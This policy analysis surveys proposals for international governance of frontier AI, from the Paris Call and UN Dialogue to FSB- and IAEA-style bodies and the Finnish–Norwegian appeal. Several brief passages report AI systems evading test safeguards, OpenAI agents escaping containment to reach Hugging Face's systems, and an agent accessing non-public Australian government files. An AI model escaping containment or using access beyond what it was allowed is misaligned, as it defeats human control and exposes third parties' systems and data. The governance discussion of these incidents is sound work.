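Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that if the United States and China treat AI mainly as a race, other countries could lose influence over the rules. Those countries could also lose influence if the two powers stopped racing and settled the rules between themselves, because they would not be part of those talks.

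### Amodei's plan to start with democracies

Dario Amodei has proposed a way to combine a club of allies with talks between rivals. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which AI improves so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps, which need not follow in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
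2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The last step has four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), deals mostly with American legislation. In it, Amodei again calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes the new incident channel. His company would benefit from rules that bound its competitors, though it has accepted the first step without waiting for them.

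The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. The article relies on a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The result depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists at all. The model has four possible outcomes:

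- Both sides pause willingly.
- Both sides race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.
- The leader pauses while the side that is behind sprints to catch up.

The third case is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that could see its rival pausing would want to pause too, so verification alone might be enough. Amodei hopes export controls will keep China from catching up, a plan the New Indian Express places in the fourth case. In the model, the side that is behind stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and a chip shortage does not increase that fear. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more to bring about an agreement than another round of chip controls. But the model is simplified, and chip controls may still slow China down even if they do not change its intentions.

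Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which it would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. Such a threat can work only if Beijing believes the throttling would stop once China agreed to a pace.

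Limits on AI would also be hard to verify. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI that improves itself to SALT, the American–Soviet arms talks that capped missile numbers. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether the AI inside is training its successor or answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests. The objection is strong against a limit on the speed of progress but weaker against a limit on compute, since inspectors with access to chips and logs could at least estimate how much compute was used.

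Critics also dispute how far a coalition of democracies should go. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies is only a beginning. It would give a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. It also argues that people exposed to a danger should help write the rules. This is a good principle, but it gives Washington and Beijing no new reason to hand over that power.

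### The Paris Call

France invited both governments and companies to sign the same text. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026, with about 50 participants, many of them by video. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, based on shared technical standards, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

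Six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Bessent and the British and Japanese prime ministers joined the discussion, but the United States, Britain and Japan did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

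Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways to interrupt their models. Tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. Libnanews (2026) notes that the communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk.

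The Paris Call includes three major American companies but not the US government. Its six signatory countries, with at most a tenth of the world's compute, could not have regulated OpenAI's training runs in the United States, but OpenAI can promise to test its own models. A company can also break its promise, and no signatory government outside the EU has an obvious way to hold it to that promise. France, Finland and the Netherlands can rely on the AI Act for models sold in Europe.

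### The United Nations

The UN has by far the widest membership. Representatives of 170 countries came to Geneva in July 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first assessment. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 experts in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

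Because every country has one vote in the General Assembly, the majority in that vote could appoint the panel's members over the objections of the United States, which has most of the world's compute. But General Assembly resolutions on such subjects do not bind states, so the majority could not have made American companies show the panel anything.

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, Costa Rica's technology minister and the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Geneva talks on safe AI. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they call for a formal route from the scientific panel's evidence into the negotiations before the Dialogue meets again in May, because scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks. They also propose a common safety baseline drawn from existing texts, such as the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code, and a fund to pay for delegates from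 poorer countries. More broadly, they want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

The fund would be cheap and would help small countries take a fuller part, since they may have no official who works on frontier AI. The release rule would be harder to agree on. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports.

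### Why larger groups agree on less

The table compares the groupings. The compute figures apply the 2025 estimate to each group's members.

| Grouping | Share of AI supercomputing | What members gain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | At least 75% | Quick agreement among allies; possible access to American models | China, India and most countries that bear the effects |
| G20 | At least 90% | Both frontier powers and the large emerging economies in one room | Most small states; the host can also leave a member out |
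| US–China channel | About 90% | Direct warnings, and no third-party veto | Every other government |
| WAICO | At least 15% | Access to Chinese technology and a founding voice | The United States and its main allies |
| Paris Call | At most 10% for the six governments | Promises from several leading companies | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| UN Dialogue | Almost all | A voice for nearly every country | American support and binding rules |

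Consensus is harder to reach in larger groups. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a draft and decides independently of the others. The chance that all n governments accept it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 90% for two governments, 70% for the G7's seven countries, 34% for the G20's 21 members, and about 1 in 20,000 for the UN's 193 members.

Governments do not decide fully independently. They follow their allies, exchange concessions and dislike objecting alone, so large groups reach consensus far more often than the formula implies. They usually get there by removing whatever any government dislikes. The Carolina Principles, which 24 times avoided asking any G20 member to change course, are an example of the resulting text.

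### Vetoes and weighted votes

Five of the UN Security Council's 15 members are permanent and hold a veto: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. A resolution on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member that dislikes a text can abstain and let it pass.

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind every country. In 2004 it required all UN members to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could in principle require similar laws for frontier models or large stocks of chips, which would make an agreement among a few powers binding on everyone. But Russia could veto a text that the United States and China both wanted, to extract a concession unrelated to AI. The permanent members could also always use their vetoes to protect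 themselves from rules that other countries would have to obey.

The IMF weights votes by quota. Its most important decisions need 85% of the vote, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them on its own.

In 2010 IMF members agreed to shift voting power towards emerging economies. The change needed US approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. An AI body that gave one member a similar veto could be unable for years to adjust its votes to a new distribution of power.

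### If votes followed compute

Some negotiators might want to weight votes by compute because they think a rule is useless if the states that own the chips reject it. For example, the United States could have 75% of the votes, China 15% and all other members a combined 10%.

| Majority required | Can the United States pass a decision alone? | Can all the others pass one without it? |
|---|---|---|
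| More than 50% | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds | Yes | No |
| 85% | No, it needs 10 points more | No |

The other countries together have only 25% of the votes, so the United States could block any decision that required a larger share. Under a simple majority, no other country's vote could change a result, so joining would give China nothing but a duty to follow American decisions. Even if decisions required 85% of the votes, China could not block one alone, because the United States and the smaller members together would have exactly 85%.

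A double majority would stop the United States from deciding alone. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses this rule. A formal vote passes only with the support of 60% of participating countries and of countries that provide 60% of contributions. If an AI body counted compute instead of contributions, the United States would need many partners to pass a decision but could still block any decision by itself.

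Negotiators could weaken that veto by dividing half the votes equally and half in proportion to compute. The IMF also divides some votes equally among its members, but only about 5.5% of the total. In an AI body with 20 members, each would get 2.5% from the equal half. Adding the compute half would give the United States 40% (2.5% + 37.5%), China 10% (2.5% + 7.5%), and the other 18 members 50% combined. The United States could lose a simple-majority vote but could still block anything that needed two-thirds. China would need about nine average-sized allies to do the same.

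If more compute meant more votes, the United States would have to accept that it could be outvoted on decisions about its own companies, which is hard to imagine while it opposes international regulation altogether. China would still have a quarter as many votes as the United States. Both countries would also have a new reason to build data centres, even though the organisation might exist to limit compute. Fixing the vote shares on a set date would remove that incentive, but it would lock in the American lead that China wants to overcome.

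## Proposals for a new council, board or agency

The G20 includes both leading AI powers but has no permanent staff. The OECD and the FSB have staff, but the OECD does not include China and the FSB has no authority over AI developers. Since 2009, a UN commission, several groups of researchers and some governments have proposed new bodies that could close such gaps. Not all of these proposals concerned AI, and none of the bodies exists in the form proposed.

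### A permanent AI committee inside the G20

*Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed that the G20 set up a permanent committee of that name. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach wrote the paper for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20, during Saudi Arabia's G20 presidency in 2020.

The committee would bring together heads of government and important non-state representatives, under co-chairs who change every year. It would sit above a working group, an advisory group and an observatory that watches for new risks. Civil society groups and countries outside the G20 could contribute to official discussions through a separate secretariat.

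The proposed body's main task would be to track AI risks, from cyberattacks to mass unemployment, and use what it learned to prepare early warnings and crisis plans. It would also map how existing rules fit together and where they conflict, and it could prepare international agreements. It would not issue or enforce rules. Jelinek and colleagues consider a single body with direct enforcement authority neither feasible nor desirable. Members would seek consensus and keep debating where they could not reach it.

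A permanent committee would keep each new G20 host from dropping its predecessor's work on AI. Like the G20 itself, though, it would seek consensus and could do little against a member that objects. The proposal predates today's frontier models and covers AI in general, without addressing compute or tests of individual models.

Every G20 member would have to agree to the committee and help pay for it. Because that might be too much to ask, Jelinek and colleagues also suggested an informal forerunner, a Coordinating Forum. Governments and other interested parties would meet regularly and voluntarily, issue joint declarations and work out how to design a later committee. The G20 would not have to reform itself first. In the version that the Global Solutions Initiative published, Jelinek and colleagues expect resistance from large powers that fear losing influence and from big companies that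 want to keep their informal access to the G20, and they expect support mainly from middle powers.

The G20 has set up neither a committee nor a forum. US opposition to new oversight bodies makes a committee very unlikely in the near future, but Britain could host a forum in 2027 without anyone's permission. Canada has already tried something similar on a small scale. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he convened G20 ministers in September 2026 to discuss safety, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

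### Councils above or around the G20

In 2009 a UN commission chaired by the economist Joseph Stiglitz proposed a Global Economic Coordination Council as a more representative alternative to the G20. The president of the General Assembly had appointed the commission to study the financial crisis. The council would have been part of the UN, at the same level as the General Assembly and the Security Council, and heads of government would have met there once a year. Countries would have shared seats in groups, so that every continent was represented and the council stayed small enough for discussion.

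The council would have tried to keep the policies of the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and other organisations consistent. It would have led by building agreement, with no power to impose rules on governments. The commission gave it no role in AI, which was hardly an economic issue in 2009. Governments never created the council. In September 2009, the month of the commission's final report, G20 leaders in Pittsburgh declared the G20 the "premier forum" for economic cooperation.

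Johnson, Larik and Ponzio (2024), in *Biennial UN-G20+ Summit*, propose keeping the G20 and adding a larger meeting every two years, during the General Assembly's high-level week in New York. G20 leaders would meet all 193 UN members, regional organisations and the heads of the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and the International Labour Organization. About half of the UN's members have no formal voice in G20 decisions, even now that the African Union has joined.

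The summit would deal with economic shocks, recovery from the pandemic and inequality, but its only power would be publicity. A small secretariat, led by the UN's deputy secretary-general and working mostly online, would prepare the meetings and publish a regular scorecard on whether participants had kept their promises. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the secretariat learn from the G20 Research Group in Toronto. The scorecard would face the same problem as the group's report on New Delhi, because vague promises are easy to keep.

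The proposal mentions AI once, listing AI regulation and the green transition among the subjects on which the G20 could take a more prominent role with the secretariat's help. It does not assign the summit any AI standards to write or AI companies to examine.

Their immediate aim was to strengthen a more modest proposal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres for the G20 to meet with the 54 members of the UN's Economic and Social Council. The UN held a first biennial summit on the world economy in September 2025, but the full UN–G20+ version has remained a proposal. Either council could take up AI if its members chose to. Researchers and politicians who came to the issue through technology have mostly looked to the FSB as a model instead.

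### Boards modelled on the FSB

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) appeals to people designing AI institutions because leaders created it quickly and without a treaty, and because it gets national regulators to work on the same risks. Robert Fay of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlined a Digital Stability Board in 2019. Rohinton Medhora, then the centre's president, and Taylor Owen of McGill University proposed it in 2020.

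The board would coordinate standards and policies for large online platforms, the data they collect and the AI they use. It would look for vulnerabilities, advise on good practice and pass its findings to bodies such as the WTO. In Fay's outline, regulators and standard-setters would do much of this through working groups, with civil society and the platforms also involved. Like the FSB, the board would depend on its members to turn its advice into law. Governments did not take up the idea. The proposal was mainly concerned with companies such as Facebook, whose power came from their users and data, but a developer of frontier models can be dangerous even with few users.

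In 2023, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board for AI. The board would try to prevent AI crises and to stop those that occur from spreading between countries. National regulators and international standard-setters would support it, and it would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which Bremmer and Suleyman compare to banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

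Besides the board, they wanted a scientific panel to establish the facts about AI and an arrangement between the United States and China to limit its most dangerous uses. By late 2026 governments had versions of the last two (the UN's scientific panel and the channel between Washington and Beijing), but not the board. Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI business, still wants government involvement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports an interview in which he said, "There is no path forward without regulation."

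The proposed International Compute Governance Consortium would deal only with compute. Its most useful members would be the economies that make advanced chips, above all Taiwan. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a UN agency would struggle to admit it, but an independent consortium could, as the WTO has. Members could agree on how to count a training run or what a chip register should record. Any power to withhold chips would still come from members' own export laws.

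### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's is the only proposed board modelled on the FSB that is backed by a head of government. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, called for a global "technology stability" body in a Bloomberg interview in mid-September 2026, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

Solomon said on 22 September that the board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, Narcity reports. The FSB does nothing comparable, because it has only a few dozen staff and leaves the examination of individual banks to national authorities. A board of that size could not test every frontier model.

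Canada could solve this in two ways. The board could divide the work among AISI and similar institutes in other countries and get its members to accept one another's results. That would stay close to the FSB model and cost little. Or the board could hire its own testers and buy its own computing power, which would make it an international laboratory. In either case, it could test a model only if the developer agreed or the developer's government required the test.

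Solomon discussed the board with his G7 counterparts that day, but Canada has not published a list of members. The United States is unlikely to join a new oversight body, but the other six G7 countries could start without it. They could compare tests and share warnings, but would depend on the goodwill of American companies for access to their models.

The plan was still unsettled on 3 December. Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set something up "very quickly", but did not directly answer whether the board was confirmed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He was speaking days after an attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an export-control system. The government said the attackers had used AI. Similar shocks have sped up the creation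 of economic bodies in the past, though this attack was far smaller in scale than the 2008 crisis.

### An agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares what it holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

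Belfield would adapt this for frontier AI. His International AI Agency would harmonise national rules, monitor how governments apply them and certify the governments that apply them properly. National regulators would oversee the companies. They would assess large training runs for risk and approve them in advance, collect reports on how data centres are used, and decide whether a developer may release a model.

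The certificate would matter because under the Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's companion proposal, countries without one could eventually be barred from importing advanced chips. The agency itself would only examine regulators and publish a judgement, while the countries that make chips would impose the penalty.

Membership would be open to any state willing to accept the checks. No government has adopted the proposal. Its designers would have to depart from the nuclear model's unequal inspection rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most members to place all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection, but it lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civil sites to open. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, the United States and China would face the lightest checks, although they have most of the compute.

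### The appeal by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations. The one-page appeal asks governments to consider a new institution. It refers to AI systems that have recently evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems.

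1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

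The first request is oddly worded because it asks companies to make a test mandatory, which only a government can do. The third commits its signatories to very little, since a government can explore an idea for years. The appeal does not ask anyone to stop or slow research.

Twenty-two leaders had signed the appeal at its launch. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as Commission president. The Finnish president's office also counts 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico, mistakenly gives 22 countries. The appeal stayed open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries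 and the Commission.

The launch signatories extend beyond rich democracies. Five are G20 countries, namely Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Turkey. The others include Nordic and Baltic countries, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Moldova, Singapore, Kenya, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan also signed, although it had helped to found China's WAICO two months earlier, so at least one government sees no conflict between the two projects.

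The signatories have little control over either frontier models or the chips used to build them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and DCNews adds Italy and Poland. Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil did not appear at the launch. Of the five economies where Belfield locates the key chip companies, only the Netherlands signed.

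On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Stubb seems to have expected this. He told Politico that he would personally prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre also drew the comparison with the IAEA, Anews reports. He hoped the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, because he finds both more focused than the UN.

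### The institution's three tasks

The institution proposed in the appeal would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Each of these tasks could be narrow or broad in scope.

Setting standards would be the easiest job for a new body, because AISI and its partner institutes already have much of the expertise. A UN institution would be open to nearly every country, so its standards would probably carry more weight under WTO law than standards from the institutes' network.

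"Enable verification" is weaker than "verify". An institution could enable verification without any right to enter data centres, by publishing test methods, training evaluators from poorer countries and keeping a list of trusted laboratories. It could also employ inspectors, as the IAEA does. The appeal allows either approach, which probably made it easier to sign but will make the next stage of negotiation harder.

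The third task is the most unusual. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. It measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but it gives less warning. In the earlier example, a company passes the European compute threshold 29 days into a 90-day training run, so governments that met then would have about two months before the model was finished. With a capability threshold, the model might already be finished by the time governments met, because evaluators can discover a dangerous ability only by testing the finished model or a copy saved during training.

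Someone would also have to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. The developer would be acting against its commercial interest by doing so, and its home government might hesitate to call a meeting about one of its own companies. An independent evaluator would be more credible to other countries but would need access to unreleased models, which the appeal can only request.

Governments would need time to meet and something to decide. Ya Libnan reports that Dario Amodei has suggested Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If the United States made either idea law, governments could meet before the next step in development. Without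 such a law, a developer could use a dangerous model to train its successor while governments were still discussing it.

Hindustan Times notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. Guterres nevertheless welcomed it and repeated its three tasks, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower task. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), it would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and run a registry of serious incidents that the scientists want to be public eventually. They also want developers to keep such systems cut off from outside networks at first.

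Governments have moved more slowly. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, although her own president had signed the appeal. Norway and Britain signed a joint statement on AI on 12 November, which the Cabinet Office published as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two countries agree to share testing methods and look for ways their international initiatives can reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention a new institution.

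### Which proposals would need a treaty

Governments could set up most of these bodies without a treaty. The G20 committee and the three stability boards would each need a charter, but their members could adopt it as a political text, as the FSB's members did. A biennial summit would need only an invitation and a willing host.

The Stiglitz commission's council is the clearest exception. To rank beside the Security Council, it would need an amendment to the UN Charter, which takes effect only after two-thirds of UN members have ratified it, including all five permanent members. The General Assembly could create a council on its own, but that council would be subordinate to the Assembly.

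Belfield's agency would almost certainly need a treaty to give its inspectors a legal right of entry and to let its certificates determine who may buy chips. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. The IAEA's statute was adopted in October 1956, almost three years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency, and came into force the following July. A weaker version of Belfield's agency could start sooner with voluntary peer reviews, like those of the FATF.

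Whether the institution in the Finnish–Norwegian appeal would need American and Chinese consent depends on what "enable verification" comes to mean. The General Assembly could vote to create a body that writes standards and calls meetings, much as it appointed its scientific panel over American opposition. But it could not give that body the right to inspect a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen. The United States and China would each have to consent to inspections.

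| Proposal | Parent body | Members | Tasks | Powers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 Coordinating Committee for AI (2020) | G20 | Heads of government and non-state representatives | Track risks, map rules, prepare agreements | Recommendations by consensus | Not created, nor was its informal forum |
| Global Economic Coordination Council (2009) | UN | Leaders who represent groups of countries | Coordinate economic policy; no AI role | Political leadership | Not created |
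| UN–G20+ summit (2024) | UN and G20 | All UN members, the G20 and heads of economic bodies | Economic shocks and inequality; AI mentioned once | Publicity through a scorecard | First UN biennial summit held in 2025; full version not adopted |
| Digital Stability Board (2020) | None; modelled on the FSB | Governments and regulators, with others in working groups | Coordinate rules on platforms, data and AI | Advice | Not created |
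| Geotechnology Stability Board (2023) | None; modelled on the FSB | Governments, with regulators and large companies involved | Prevent and contain AI crises | Those its member governments give it | Not created |
| Canada's technology stability board (2026) | None yet; talks in the G7 | Not announced | Evaluate models before release | Not announced | Canada is negotiating with allies |
| International AI Agency (2024) | Modelled on the IAEA | States that accept its checks | Harmonise, monitor and certify national rules | Certificates, backed by access to chips | Academic proposal |
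| Institution in the Finnish–Norwegian appeal (2026) | Probably the UN | Open to UN members | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Not specified | 21 countries and the European Commission had backed exploring it by 22 September |

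## Arguments for and against creating a new body

Most proposals for a new body start from the complaint that nobody is responsible for frontier AI as a whole. Opponents reply that national regulators can handle it, or that a new body would be slow, rigid and easy to capture. Several of these objections apply to some designs much more than to others, so a government could accept them and still support a modest new body.

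### Who is in charge when something goes wrong

Gabriela Ramos writes in IPS Journal that she and the economist Mariana Mazzucato asked several years ago who is in charge if something goes wrong with AI. She thinks the question remains unanswered.

In June, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after a report that users could get around a safeguard. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal. An Australian review found that no sensitive personal data was involved.

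Governments acted in both cases, with the United States issuing an order and Australia investigating. But foreign customers who lost access had no international body that could examine the evidence for the order, and Australia had none that could question an American developer on its behalf. Defenders of the present system can argue that governments settle such matters between themselves. Australia probably can, as a close American ally, but a country with less influence in Washington may not get an answer.

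This argument supports a body that receives reports, knows whom to call and has an agreed right to information. The body would not need inspectors for this. A new body could make the confusion worse if its founding text left unclear which organisation leads in an emergency.

Existing mandates also each cover only part of the problem. Ramos writes that when the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, its peace and security mandate kept jobs, inequality and discrimination largely out of the debate. Many members also warned the Council not to intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The FSB deals with AI only where it affects finance.

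Separate mandates can produce contradictory rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For almost three decades it encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut emissions of such gases.

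Dividing AI governance among several bodies may still make sense. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes AI as a set of loosely connected problems. Diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons have little need to coordinate with engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses. This is a good argument against one agency for all AI, but it is weaker for frontier models. A single decision to release one can affect banks, hospitals and armies at once, and no sector's regulator is responsible for that decision. This gap supports creating a body with a narrow mandate for frontier models and compute. Ramos wants evaluations to cover AI's impact on people as well, which would bring the new body into fields where other UN agencies already work.

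### A permanent home for staff and secrets

Testing an unreleased model takes rare skills and secure access. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations must compete for the same machine-learning experts and pay for the same expertise several times. A single permanent team could avoid this duplication. A company might also be more willing to show an unreleased model to one team with fixed security rules than to testers from twenty governments. Each developer currently sets its own criteria for who may use its most powerful cyber tools.

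A new international body would have to hire many of the people it needs away from AISI and its partner institutes. It would also be another target for spies. If a thief copied a model's weights from the body's computers, nobody could recall them. Testers could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and taking only their results home.

An existing organisation could also provide a permanent home. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own, houses the staff of the FSB and the Basel Committee. The OECD could house AI testers in the same way, although China might object because it is not a member. The need for confidential access is therefore a strong argument for permanent staff but a weaker one for a new organisation.

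### How quickly governments built earlier bodies

Ramos writes, "Governments know how to move quickly when they want." She recalls from her years at the OECD that in a crisis they concentrated on the problem and what a new body had to do, rather than spending years on long communiqués. Two of her examples are the International Energy Agency (IEA), through which oil-importing countries share emergency supplies, and the FATF. The table adds the FSB and the IAEA.

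| Body | Trigger | Founding | Time taken | When its main tools came into use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Arab oil embargo, October 1973 | November 1974 | 13 months | First joint release of oil stocks, January 1991 |
| FATF | UN convention on drug trafficking, December 1988 | July 1989 | 7 months | First recommendations, April 1990; first public list, June 2000 |
| FSB | Collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | April 2009 | 7 months | First peer review, March 2010 |
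| IAEA | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | July 1957 | Almost 12 years | Inspections of all nuclear material in most countries, after a 1968 treaty |

Deciding which event counts as the trigger is partly a matter of judgement. The FATF followed years of concern about drug money, with no sudden shock. The IAEA was founded three years and eight months after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, but counting from that date leaves out the United States' failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

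Ramos is right about the three faster bodies, all of which had help from existing institutions. Governments set up the IEA within the OECD, the OECD housed the FATF's staff, and the FSB took over a forum that had existed since 1999. None of the three had to send inspectors into a rival's secret facilities. The IAEA is a better precedent for a body that would verify a joint limit between the United States and China, and it took much longer to set up. Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantive powers only later, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

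The list also leaves out bodies that governments tried and failed to create. In 1948, more than 50 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved it, and the World Trade Organization did not open until 1995.

A possible trigger for an AI body came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped containment during a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control over AI. If countries created a new body as quickly after this trigger as they created the FSB, it would exist by February 2027. At the IEA's pace it would exist by August 2027, three months before the Manchester summit, and at the IAEA's by 2038.

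### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued against a global AI body in 2026. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he told G20 ministers that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem", GDN Online reports. The ministers also favoured existing rules in their Carolina Principles.

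Kratsios mainly argues that national authorities are enough. He told the Security Council on 23 September that the American government had worked with frontier developers on tests, set up clearinghouses for fixing software weaknesses and clarified which law enforcement powers apply, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said that Americans' elected representatives would make laws for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

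National laws have advantages. Voters can remove the politicians who write them, and a medicines regulator knows more about drug trials than an AI agency would. But while Kenya's parliament can make rules for Kenyan hospitals, it has no practical way to make a developer in California test a model before training its successor. The 18-day shutdown shows how one government's decision can affect users everywhere. If Kratsios were right that national authorities suffice, no new body, even a voluntary one, would have anything useful to do.

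Ramos also quotes him as telling the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." She replies that governments should start with what an international body needs to do, and then give it the expertise and budget to do it. Its tasks would include setting standards, keeping mandatory registries of risks and running an emergency mechanism, with support from an independent technical staff.

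Ramos's order of work answers this second claim well. A body that tested models and collected incident reports would produce some of the understanding that Kratsios finds missing. His claim would also rule out the national laws he recommends, unless legislators understand AI better than international officials do. The United States acted under uncertainty in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models on evidence that outsiders had no clear way to review. Poor understanding is a good reason to delay detailed, binding rules, whether national or international, but not to delay testing. However, Ramos does not say who would pay for the experts or how they would gain access to American models if Washington objected.

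### Rules that may outlast their usefulness

One objection, described in The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), is that an institution built now would reflect today's technology, employ people chosen for today's problems and be slow to correct. Cihon and colleagues call such institutions brittle. The features that make them stable can also stop them from adapting. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s.

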